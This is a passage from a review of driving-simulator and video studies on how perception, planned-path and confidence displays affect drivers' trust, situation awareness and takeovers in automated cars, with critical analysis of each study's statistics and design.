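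After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust and how safe they had felt. Drivers with boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04). The average situation awareness rating was 5.2 out of 7. The boxes did not significantly raise trust.

Showing the planned path, by contrast, raised trust by about 16 points on its own and by about 21 points when combined with boxes, compared with no display. The average rating was 46 and the highest was 91. Situation awareness was 0.45 points lower with the combination than with boxes alone, and Wang and colleagues suggest information overload as a possible reason.

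The system's performance hardly justifies the increase in trust. Drivers gave their ratings just after failures in which they had to intervene, and the car performed no better for those who saw its path. Some of the increase may reflect the uneventful driving between hazards, or drivers' approval of a car that reveals its mistakes.

The paper is inconsistent about situation awareness at night. Its results section reports that awareness was 0.25 points lower at night than by day, but its discussion and conclusion describe it as higher and attribute this to a "night-time vigilance effect". The other measurements fit the results section better, since drivers at night took over less often and 0.6 seconds later. The paper therefore provides little basis for concluding that darkness made drivers more aware.

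Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that the paper counts, or about 85 per cent, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events. On average, they took over 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They took over about a second later when the hazard was hidden than when it was visible. The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2).

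Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver started to respond in time. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel, so they could not measure whether the driver would have braked hard enough or swerved into another vehicle.

### The indirect effect through situation awareness

Wang and colleagues still conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by improving their situation awareness. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits a display's effect into two parts. The indirect effect passes through a third variable, here situation awareness, and the direct effect is the remainder.

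For the boxes, the calculation goes as follows. The display raised situation awareness by 0.84 in the statistical model, which measures it somewhat differently from the simple comparison above. Each unit of situation awareness went with an increase of 0.51 in the tendency to take over successfully. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.43. The table shows the results for all three displays, with the two effects added together in the last row:

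| Effect on takeover success, compared with no display | Boxes | Planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through situation awareness | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Direct | 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Sum | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with full mediation, in which a display works mainly by improving situation awareness.

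The units are roughly those of the z scale in signal detection theory. If drivers without a display took over successfully 80 per cent of the time, an increase of 0.44 would bring them to about 90 per cent. That would be a valuable improvement, but the estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the direct effect of the boxes ran from −0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 80 per cent, that means anything between a fall to about 56 per cent and a rise to about 94 per cent, which is too wide a range to show that the direct effect is zero.

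The evidence is stronger for the first link in the calculation, from display to situation awareness, than for the second, from situation awareness to takeovers. The experimenters assigned displays at random, so a difference in ratings between the groups is probably due to the displays. They did not assign drivers to be more or less aware, so the second link may reflect differences between drivers. For example, a skilled driver may both notice more and react sooner, whatever the display.

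Another difficulty is that drivers rated their situation awareness after they had either taken over or failed to do so. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian had a reason to report having been aware of the situation, so success may have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers.

A significant indirect effect is not enough to conclude that a display works. Suppose that a display makes drivers feel more aware but does not help them take over, and that drivers who take over in time rate their awareness more highly afterwards. Both links would be positive, and so would their product, the indirect effect, even though the display had prevented no crashes. A negative direct effect would cancel it out. The planned-path results fit this pattern, with an indirect effect of 0.33, a direct effect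 of −0.34 and a sum close to zero, but they do not prove that this explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings partly reflected drivers' awareness during the events, not just hindsight. Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity during each event and found that drivers who later reported higher situation awareness had weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Other researchers have linked this pattern to visual attention. But the relationship between alpha waves and ratings was weak, and the model that included it explained only about 5 per cent of the variation.

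The benefit in time also appears small. Each additional point of situation awareness was associated with a takeover 157 milliseconds earlier. At that rate, the 0.61 points that drivers gained from the boxes would correspond to takeovers about a tenth of a second earlier, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels 1.6 metres. To establish that situation awareness causes better takeovers, researchers would need to measure it before the outcome is known, for example by freezing the simulator as a hazard comes into view. They could also vary it by some means other than the display.

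### Interventions when the car was coping

Two small pilot studies with augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the road scene, provide some evidence on whether displays stop drivers from taking over needlessly.

In Faria, Merenda and colleagues' *The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover* (2021), eight people rode through busy and quiet intersections in a simulated level 2 car. In half of the events, boxes marked the vehicles and pedestrians. The car replayed an expert's recorded drive, so taking over was optional. Participants took over in 19 of the 96 events with boxes (20 per cent) and 34 of the 96 without them (35 per cent).

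When drivers did take over with the boxes on, they acted about 0.6 seconds sooner, braked harder and stopped further from the intersection. Faria and colleagues interpret the results as signs of greater trust and better awareness. In events without a takeover, the longest single look at the road ahead lasted 14 seconds with boxes and 6 seconds without. The researchers could not tell whether the boxes were guiding drivers' attention or distracting them.

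The pilot by Hu and colleagues had a similar result. A motorcycle came into conflict with the car at an intersection, and in the high-risk version the car braked by itself. Drivers took over least often with the augmented-reality display and most often with the plain instrument panel. The difference between the three displays was barely significant (p = 0.049). Trust ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.76), so the display may have changed drivers' behavior without changing their reported trust.

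Fewer needless takeovers would be a benefit, but we cannot tell from either study whether drivers judged the situation better or were just more reluctant to intervene. Suppose the drop from 35 to 20 per cent in the study by Faria and colleagues came purely from reluctance, with no change in the drivers' sensitivity to danger. By the signal detection formulas, drivers who would have caught 90 per cent of real failures without boxes would then catch only 79 per cent with them. If the boxes instead helped drivers recognise when the car did not need their help, drivers might still catch 90 per cent or more. The drop itself is also uncertain, because each study had only eight participants.

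### Which designs can detect over-reliance and under-reliance

An experiment can detect over-reliance only if the car fails, and under-reliance only if drivers have a chance to take over when it is coping. Several of these experiments included both kinds of situation but reported results for only one:

| Experiment | Evidence of over-reliance | Evidence of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | Slow responses to the two hazards in the car's lane | Possible from the harmless hazards in the next lane, but no result reported |
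| Yang, Saito and colleagues | Late takeovers for oncoming vehicles | No result reported |
| Motorcycle cutting in, 2023 | Late, hard braking | No result reported |
| SIP-adus, dashboard and windscreen | Slow intervention | Possible by comparing two detectors, but no result reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Missed failures and late takeovers | Takeovers away from the hazards recorded, but no result reported |
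| Faria and colleagues | None, because the car did not have to fail | Optional takeovers |
| Hu and colleagues | None, because the car braked by itself | Takeovers when the car was coping |

The omission matters most for Wang and colleagues, who counted any takeover within about ten seconds of the first sign of a hazard as a success and takeovers at other times as errors. Comparing these errors between the displays would have shown whether better results came with more false alarms.

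The dashboard and windscreen experiment came closest to a test of resolution, because one version of the system recognised motorcycles and cones and the other did not. Drivers used both versions with each display. If the boxes calibrated trust, drivers should have relied more around motorcycles on the version that recognised them, and the difference should have been larger with boxes than without them. SIP-adus reports its conclusions for each display but not for each version of the system.

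A stronger experiment would use both a more capable and a less capable detector, include both failures and harmless situations, and record every intervention. It would also need many more participants than the twelve Wang and colleagues had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in missed failures from 15 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 680 failures in each group. With six failures per driver, that means about 115 drivers for each display, and more once the analysis accounts for the similarity among responses from the same driver. Staging more failures per driver would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also keep drivers on their guard and make the experiment less like an ordinary journey, in which the car may not fail at all.

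## Simulator experiments that show confidence, traffic or planned path instead

When a display draws boxes around detected objects, the driver still has to judge whether the car will handle them. Other displays help more directly by showing information such as how hard the car can brake, its confidence about its surroundings or its planned path. Many experiments on these displays used level 3 automation, which lets drivers look away from the road. These experiments mostly measure how well a display prepares drivers for a takeover request, and provide less evidence about how level 2 drivers respond to failures that come without warning.

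### Braking limits and surrounding traffic

He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (2021), compared three displays in a simulated level 2 car. Half of their 48 drivers were novices, and half had held a full licence for at least eight years. Sixteen drivers used each display:

- The baseline display showed only whether the adaptive cruise control and automatic steering were on.
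- The capability display drew up to four bars on the road ahead. More bars meant that the car could cope with harder braking by the vehicle in front, and four meant that it could cope with a sudden stop. If the car could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision, the bars turned red and a takeover request sounded.
- The traffic display had the same bars and takeover request, plus a small diagram in the corner of the windscreen. The diagram showed nearby vehicles, the paths they might take and where they might come into conflict.

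Each driver met eight traffic situations that an attentive person could anticipate. In one of them, the driver approached a slow truck in the next lane with a car closing in behind it. The shrinking gap was a cue that the car might pull out, and the car's turn signal then confirmed this. Drivers could choose to do a word-matching task on a touchscreen at any time during the drives.

Three raters watched videos of the drivers' hands and feet to judge whether the drivers had anticipated each event. Drivers could anticipate an event by acting before it began, such as braking or lowering the set speed, or by preparing to act, such as moving a foot towards the pedal. The researchers also measured the shortest gap to the vehicle in front, in seconds of travel.

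| | Baseline | Capability | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating an event, relative to baseline | 1 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Gap when the driver had to act | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
| Gap when the car could cope | Longer | Shortest | Longer |
| Trust on a 7-point scale, relative to baseline | 0 | +1.59 | +0.94 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For example, if drivers with the baseline display had anticipated 30 per cent of events, these ratios would put the figure at about 10 per cent with the capability display and 53 per cent with the traffic display.

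The capability display seems to have encouraged drivers to wait for the takeover request. None of the 16 drivers who used it acted before an event in any of their 128 situations. They looked at the cues later and for less of the time, and paid more attention to the touchscreen. Some prepared to intervene but waited for the request before acting. Waiting was reasonable in this experiment, because the request never failed and these drivers still kept a longer gap than the baseline group when they had to act. But waiting would be dangerous in a car that cannot detect all of its own failures.

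Both displays raised trust, but the traffic display improved drivers' anticipation while the capability display reduced it. In questionnaires, drivers also rated the automation as more satisfying with the capability display.

### Telling failures from harmless situations

In four of the eight situations, the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision. The other four were versions of the same scenes that the driver's car could handle. For example, the car that pulled out from behind the truck was 24 km/h slower than the driver's car in one version and only 8 km/h slower in the other.

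Including both versions made this a test of appropriate reliance. A display that only made drivers nervous would lower their criterion, so they would intervene more in both versions, while one that helped them judge the car's limits would raise their sensitivity, so they would intervene more only when necessary.

The results are mixed. The effect of the displays on anticipation did not differ significantly between the two versions of the scenario (p = 0.19), so there is little evidence that the traffic diagram helped drivers pick out the situations in which they were needed. But the test was hard, because the two versions looked similar before the event began. Preparing for a harmless event also has almost no downside, since a driver who holds a foot over the brake has not yet intervened.

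The gaps more strongly support He and colleagues' conclusion that traffic information led to more appropriate reliance. Compared with the baseline, the traffic display lengthened the gap when the driver had to act and made no significant difference when the car could handle the situation. But the takeover request may explain part of this pattern, since it sounded only when the driver had to act. Testing the traffic diagram without the takeover request would have separated the two effects.

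The diagram also had better information than a real perception display. Its data on positions, speeds and likely paths came directly from the simulator, so it never missed a vehicle. It also showed only the vehicles that were relevant to the coming conflict. He and colleagues suggest that a real car could get some of this information from radar, but would rely heavily on messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment. Their experiment is good evidence that drivers benefit from accurate traffic information, but it does not test whether they can learn a detector's limits by watching its mistakes.

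### How sure the system is

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a confidence display, a symbol that appeared when a highly automated car was uncertain. The drivers did other tasks, as level 3 drivers may, and used both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also had better situation awareness, trusted the automation more and knew more about its fallibility.

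*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes the symbol as a schematic face with an uncertain expression. It also describes a 2013 experiment in which Helldin and colleagues showed the system's uncertainty as seven bars on the instrument panel. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. This result is close to ideal at level 3, but at level 2 looking away for longer would be a failure to supervise.

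Kunze and colleagues ran a level 3 experiment with 34 drivers. The car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while visibility varied in four steps between about 90 metres in thick fog and 1,000 metres. Half the drivers saw an animated heart on the instrument panel, with its rate shown as a number. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in thick fog, when the car's sensors would be least reliable. The screen flashed red whenever the rate went up. All the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet and occasionally rated, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely.

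Drivers without the heartbeat display trusted the car about equally in fog and clear air. With it, trust rose by about 16 percentage points for each step of better visibility, or nearly 50 points from the thickest fog to the clearest air, so the display improved the resolution of trust. Drivers with the display also did less of the search task and watched the road more when the fog was thick.

At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit it. Drivers with the heartbeat responded only slightly sooner, and the difference was not significant, but they handled the takeover better:

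| | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to first response | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Correct answers about the traffic when the simulator froze | 49% | 68% |
| Effort on a 7-point scale | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The last row shows the display's drawback. Drivers complained that they had to keep checking the heart for changes, and they spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They completed less of the search task even in clear air. The other five measures of workload, such as mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly. For a level 2 driver, the time spent looking at the heart would matter more than the effort.

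It is also unclear how well the drivers' trust matched the real risk. The heart rate was a direct function of visibility, and the car drove without a fault through several stretches of fog before its one failure. Nobody knows whether the car deserved 50 points less trust in thick fog, or 10, or 80. The experiment shows that people will adjust their trust to a confidence signal, and drivers would probably do the same if a real car's confidence scores were wrong.

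### Why uncertainty information can raise or lower trust

The uncertain face raised trust, while the heartbeat lowered it in fog without raising it in clear air. A well-calibrated driver could produce both results, though they may look contradictory. Suppose a car fails in 5 per cent of situations and shows a warning symbol in 10 per cent, including 80 per cent of those in which it fails.

| | Share of situations | Chance that the car copes |
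|---|---|---|
| Without a display | 100% | 95% |
| Symbol off | 90% | 98.9% |
| Symbol on | 10% | 60% |

With the display, the driver should trust the car slightly more than before for most of the journey and far less when the symbol appears. Researchers should therefore record a fall in trust if they ask while the symbol is on and a small rise if they ask at any other time. They could also record a rise if they ask about the automation as a whole, because a car that warns of four failures in five is safer to use than one that fails equally often without warning.

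The change in trust needed also depends on how much drivers trusted this car without a display. Those who trusted it at 70 per cent would need to trust it more, and those who trusted it completely would need to trust it less.

But neither a rise nor a fall in trust proves good calibration. A friendly face might raise trust simply because people like it, and a racing heart might lower it by making them anxious. The heartbeat experiment provides stronger evidence because trust varied with the conditions. To be equally convincing, the result reported by Beller and colleagues would have to show that the symbol widened the difference in trust between the reliable and unreliable versions of the car.

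### Warnings of approaching limits

In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested whether such information becomes more useful with practice. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used level 2 automation in a simulator once a week for three weeks. Half had a basic display that showed whether the automation was on. The other half also saw a coloured cloud that grew as the system approached a limit. Yellow meant the limit was getting closer, and red meant the car would soon reach it. An icon and a short message explained the cause and what to do, such as slowing to 85 km/h for a sharp bend. Sounds and steering wheel vibrations also signalled when the automatic steering switched off.

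The first and last drives each contained 20 events, which were bends, traffic jams, missing lane markings and patches of fog. The automation handled 16 and reached a limit in the other four. After each of these drives, the researchers asked 12 questions about what the system could do.

Drivers with the cloud gave significantly better answers to two of the 12 questions. They were more aware that the car could not steer through every bend (an average score of 6.2 out of 10, against 4.3) and that it could not always brake enough for a slow vehicle ahead (3.8 against 2.0). Even with the display, most drivers evidently overestimated the car's braking. If the display had no effect and the questions were independent, at least two significant differences would still appear about 12 per cent of the time.

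The messages may have been too brief to teach drivers more. Knowledge improved for bends and traffic jams, where the messages stayed on screen for about 20 seconds and 8 seconds, but not for fog or missing lane markings, where they stayed for only 3 seconds. Practice improved several answers in both groups but did not make the cloud more of an advantage.

Better knowledge mostly did not lead to better driving. After the steering switched off in a bend, drivers with the cloud stayed no closer to the middle of the lane than drivers with the basic display, and they did not keep a longer gap in traffic jams. They drove better only in fog, averaging about 0.3 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the basic display group. The sounds and vibrations could have caused this improvement, since the basic display group had neither.

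Between the first and last drives, trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale in the group with the cloud, and by zero in the other group. The group with the cloud also reported a higher workload (21.6 versus 16.2 on a scale that runs to 60). Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that extra information about the automation is reassuring, but reassurance would be a poor reason to trust a car whose limits drivers still did not fully understand. The researchers do not report how often drivers intervened in the 16 events that the car could handle, so it is unclear whether the extra trust reduced needless interventions.

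In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues found that simpler warnings had no measurable effect on drivers' understanding of the system (p = 0.93) or their trust in it (p = 0.75). The 48 drivers each drove twice with a simulated level 3 system and twice with a simulated level 4 system. For half of them, an icon turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, whenever the system met a difficulty such as worn lane markings or a motorcycle ahead.

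How the car drove mattered more. At worn lane markings, the level 3 car wandered in its lane while the level 4 car stayed steady. Drivers' trust in the level 3 car fell between the first and second drives, but trust in the level 4 car did not. The warning appeared in the same places for both cars, so it was a poor guide to whether anything would go wrong, and drivers had good reason to judge each car by its steering instead.

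### Where the car will go next

In a 2019 experiment on planned-path displays, 48 carmaker employees supervised a level 2 car on a simulated urban expressway with their hands off the wheel. Half saw a head-up display with three pointers that constantly marked where in the lane the car would be in one, two and three seconds. The other half saw an arrow only when the planned path changed. Both displays also showed a yellow triangle when the car detected an object in its way.

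After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object and drove straight towards it without warning. The researchers analysed 44 of the drivers. Of those with the pointers, 19 of 21 avoided the object (90 per cent), compared with 13 of 23 with the arrow (57 per cent). Drivers with the pointers also took hold of the wheel about 4.0 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 2.2 seconds for drivers with the arrow.

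This is some of the best evidence that a display can help a level 2 driver catch a silent failure. Earlier in the drive, drivers had seen the car steer around an object it had detected, so they knew how the pointers should move. When the pointers stayed in line with the next object, drivers could easily see that the car was heading for it. Unlike boxes, a planned path can also reveal planning errors.

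By contrast, the planned path display that Wang and colleagues tested raised trust but did not significantly affect takeovers. Their drivers faced six failures each and may have been watching for the next one, in which case a display could help them less. The drivers in the 2019 experiment had only one failure, after 20 minutes without any. This is closer to real driving, although 20 minutes is still short.

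The 2019 experiment compared two ways of showing a path, so it does not show how drivers would have performed with no path displayed. It also did not measure trust or count needless interventions. The result would have been the same if the pointers had made drivers quicker to grab the wheel in general. Ruling this out would require a test that includes objects the car avoids at the last moment and records whether drivers with the pointers refrain from intervening.

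### Teaching the limits by voice

All these displays compete for the driver's attention, sometimes just when the driver most needs to watch the road. A car could instead explain its limits after the danger has passed. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 and a simulated level 3 car. The car could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog with visibility below 40 metres. All the drivers read about these limits in a manual before driving.

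The drivers then went through 13 situations with different combinations of curves and fog, and the car issued a takeover request in eight of them. One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Sharp curve, take over!" A third group heard the cause and then, after switching the automation back on, an explanation that included the exact limit.

In the final situation, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather and the takeover request failed. The automation switched off when it reached its limit, and drivers who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether drivers knew which of the 13 earlier situations the car could handle.

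| | Request only | Request and cause | Request, cause and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Crashed | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Median test score out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |

Hearing the cause improved drivers' knowledge but hardly reduced crashes. The explanation appears to be what reduced them, perhaps because it gave drivers a rule they could apply. Signs on the simulated road showed each curve's radius, so a driver who remembered the 230-metre figure could recognise a 150-metre curve as too sharp. A rule would be much harder to apply to limits that no road sign shows, such as a detector's difficulty with half-hidden cyclists.

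The groups were small. The number of crashes differed significantly across all three (p = 0.044), but comparing only the two groups that heard the cause, which isolates the effect of the explanation, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Drivers with higher test scores tended to take over earlier, though the correlation was modest (0.35). The explanations did not increase workload.

The car was level 3, but the final test resembled level 2 driving because no alarm sounded and the drivers had no other task. Drivers watching a film would probably have done worse. Matsuo and colleagues also included five situations in which the car needed no help, but do not report whether the explanations made drivers take over needlessly in them. They did not measure trust either, so the benefit may have come from knowledge alone.

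### Learning from failures

Drivers can also adjust their trust by experiencing failures, without any special display. Two simulator experiments published in 2020 examined this at level 3. In the second, which had 47 participants, some cars malfunctioned and brought themselves to a safe stop. Among drivers who had received no explanation of such malfunctions, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. After the car had driven normally for a while, their trust was back to almost 5.6 at the next measurement.

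Another group had learned beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors, and had practised with a malfunction. Their trust barely changed, falling from 5.75 to 5.67. The advance explanation may have made the failure less alarming. Good calibration could also explain the result, since people who already expect occasional failures have little to learn from one, but then the group should have trusted the car less to begin with, and their initial trust was not significantly lower. With only 11 or 12 people in each of these groups, the difference between them could also be due to chance.

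More serious failures have a larger effect. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people each completed three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated level 3 car, with videos to watch on a tablet. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust immediately fell by about a third, whether the swerves came early or late in the drive. When they came early, leaving time to observe the recovery, trust began to rise within seconds of the second swerve and eventually recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more during the failures, then returned to their videos.

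The first two drives had no such failures but differed in risk. One took place in sunshine. The other had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves within the lane, and drivers believed they could lose half their payment if they drove badly.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust out of 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

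Trust and reliance changed together in this experiment, without a confidence display. In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers without the heartbeat hardly lowered their trust in the car when it was foggy. The swerves may explain the difference, because they gave drivers direct evidence that the car was having trouble, while the car in the fog drove as smoothly as before. A confidence display could be most useful when the risk has increased but the car's behaviour has not yet changed. The threat of losing money could also have contributed to the difference, as could the order of the drives, since everybody did the low-risk drive first.

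Ebinger and colleagues see the slow return of trust as a problem because drivers miss the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they suggest helping drivers to recalibrate. But the recovery may have been too fast. A car that leaves its lane twice in 15 minutes is dangerous, and a few minutes of normal driving are weak evidence that the fault has gone. A car that fails once an hour on average still has about a 92 per cent chance of driving for five minutes without a failure. Drivers who judge it by those five minutes will soon trust it as much as before, although nobody has repaired it.

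## Studies in which people watch and rate but do not drive

In most of the simulator experiments described so far, people could brake or steer. In many other studies, participants ride in a simulated car they cannot control, or watch a recorded drive at home, and then answer questionnaires. Most of this research concerns level 4 and 5 cars, whose occupants are passengers. Some of it concerns remote assistants, who help such cars from a control centre, and one study used videos of a level 2 car.

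With online videos, researchers can cheaply recruit hundreds of people and show them the output of a real detector, including its mistakes, without endangering anyone. But these studies can only measure understanding, stated trust and situation awareness, because the participants cannot intervene.

### Colouring the detected objects

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, tested displays that colour each detected object by class. In their first study, 32 people watched five versions of a 50-second ride through a simulated city. One version had no display, and the other four coloured either road users alone or road users and signs. The colours appeared either on a dashboard tablet or directly over the objects, as if the whole windscreen were a display.

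After each version, viewers rated their own situation awareness on a ten-item questionnaire called SART, which combines three scores:

Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seems to require, and supply is how much the person feels able to give. The total can range from −14 to 46. It averaged 19.6 when the windscreen overlay coloured both road users and signs, compared with 16.3 without a display and 16.9 when the tablet showed the same objects.

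Trust averaged 5.17 with that overlay and 4.29 without a display, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.051). The p-value would have been about 0.005 without a strict correction for comparing ten pairs of versions, so this is fairly good evidence that the overlay raised trust in a car whose detections were perfect.

Viewers also seem to have treated uncoloured objects as undetected. When the overlay coloured only road users, viewers rated the car's ability to recognise signs significantly lower than when it coloured signs too. Drivers would have to make the same inference to learn from a missing box that the car had missed an object. In this study the inference was wrong, because the designers had chosen not to colour the signs. Owners of a production car whose display omits some detected objects could make the same mistake.

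One question, how far away the car could detect objects, had a correct answer of 35 metres. Viewers guessed about 30 metres for road users and 35 for signs. Their guesses did not differ significantly between the versions, so the display did not noticeably improve this part of their mental model.

For the second study, the researchers filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and used a neural network to colour the objects in the video. The colours flickered when the network's output changed from frame to frame. Each of 41 new participants watched the drive with and without the colours. Situation awareness was again higher with the colours (21.0 versus 16.6), but trust was virtually the same (3.32 versus 3.31).

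One viewer wrote that the colours had revealed how poor the car's recognition was, and that they had trusted the car more without the colours. On average, though, viewers rated its recognition higher with the display. Average trust did not change, which could mean that the display had no effect on trust, or that it raised some people's trust and lowered others'. Changes in both directions would be compatible with calibration, but the researchers did not compare each person's trust with what the network could do.

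### When graphics change opinions of the driving

A display can show what a car has detected, what it predicts other road users will do and where it plans to go. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, tested every combination of the three with 216 people in the United States. Each person watched one of eight versions of a recorded city drive. Colours marked detected objects, symbols above pedestrians showed whether they were likely to cross, and arrows showed the paths of other vehicles and the car itself.

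In the 2022 study, colouring the detected objects had no significant effect on trust or overall situation awareness. The 2021 result may have differed because those viewers saw the drive both with and without colours, which invited them to compare the two, while each 2022 viewer saw only one version.

Seeing the predictions made viewers think less of the car. On seven-point scales, those who saw them rated its recognition of pedestrians at 4.51, compared with 5.65 for those who did not, and its steering at 5.64, compared with 5.99. Some of the predictions were wrong, which gave viewers reason to think less of the car's predictions. They had no such reason to rate its steering lower, because the car followed exactly the same course in every version. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgements of others.

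Colley and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of overtrust, because people who saw no graphics rated the car as highly as those who did, or higher, although they knew nothing about how it worked. The researchers thought it unlikely that these viewers' trust was already well calibrated, since they had reported only a medium interest in automated cars, but interest is weak evidence of knowledge. Viewers may also have disliked the graphics, since they found the versions with predictions more cluttered and more mentally demanding. To establish overtrust, the researchers would have needed a measure of how much trust the car deserved.

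Two later studies found the opposite pattern. In the second, *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), 238 people watched a recorded drive through a quieter town. Some saw the car's planned path, some the predicted paths of other vehicles, some both and some neither.

| Average rating | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
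| Trust without the planned path (out of 5) | 3.54 | 3.41 |
| Trust with the planned path (out of 5) | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| Steering without predictions (out of 7) | 5.99 | 5.51 |
| Steering with predictions (out of 7) | 5.64 | 5.93 |

All four differences were statistically significant, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in the graphics may explain it. In 2022, the researchers drew the vehicles' paths by hand and included symbols for pedestrians in the predictions. In 2023, they calculated the paths with working software and showed predictions only for vehicles. The 2023 instructions also explained what the lines and their colours meant, while those printed in the 2022 paper did not explain the graphics.

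The planned path also raised trust in the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues, where drivers rated a car that had just failed. Together, these results suggest that the effect of a planned path on trust depends heavily on how the path looks and what else is on the screen. A designer could therefore raise or lower trust without changing how the car drives.

### Three days of watching

Drivers would see a perception display every day, so its effect after repeated use may matter more than the first impression it makes. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, asked 50 people to watch videos of a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. The six videos each lasted eight minutes and followed the same route through Ulm. Colours marked detected objects, and symbols showed whether pedestrians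 were likely to cross.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and viewers felt safer. Situation awareness and mental workload did not change significantly. Everyone watched the videos in the same order, so differences between the drives could explain some of the change. Nobody watched the drives without the display, so the increase in trust may also have come from getting used to the car. Drivers in Beggiato's road study likewise came to trust adaptive cruise control more over their first few drives.

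Viewers noticed many mistakes in the display. One said it had marked a statue as a person, another said it had missed people at a bus stop, and some said the flickering symbols made them anxious. Jansen and colleagues suggest that such errors helped calibrate trust by reminding viewers of the system's limits. But trust rose even though the errors continued. The car completed every trip without an incident, so viewers may have concluded that the errors were harmless.

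The evening drives also provide little evidence of better resolution. Some viewers commented that the system detected objects poorly after dark, but average trust and the average rating for detecting vehicles were both slightly higher after the evening drives than after the morning ones (3.73 and 3.69 for trust). But viewers always watched the evening drive second, so familiarity could have hidden an effect of darkness.

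*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, July 2026) found that trust did not rise with time alone. Its 74 participants also took part on three days, but watched a simulated ride. Some had no display. Others saw an average of experts' designs, a design they had made themselves, or one that software had adjusted to their ratings. The software proposed a design, collected the viewer's ratings and used them to choose the next design. It could change 16 features, such as colour transparency and the size of the planned path.

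After the first day, the researchers kept the display fixed for some viewers, while the software kept adjusting it once a day for others. Overall, trust did not change significantly from day to day. Viewers whose display kept changing reported significantly more trust. Their average rating was 4.3 out of 5 on the first day and 4.7 on the third. They also rated the display as more useful and attractive over time, while ratings of the fixed displays fell.

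The gap in trust between the two groups did not grow significantly over the three days, so some of it may have existed on the first day, before the researchers treated the groups differently. However, the paper describes the first-day ratings as close.

Trust was one of the ratings that the software was designed to increase. Because the car drove no better, any increase in trust came from changes to its graphics. The same method could make people trust a dangerous car. To calibrate trust, the software would need a different goal, such as reducing the gap between what viewers predict the car will detect and what it detects.

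Neither study shows whether a display's effect lasts. The 2025 study had no group without a display, and the 2026 study left its no-display group out of the comparisons between designs. Three days is also short compared with the months or years that people own a car.

### Boxes and colours for remote assistants

A level 4 car that cannot handle a situation may stop safely and wait for help from a remote assistant. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing the car's detections would help these assistants understand the car. They recruited 114 people online and asked them to imagine being remote assistants.

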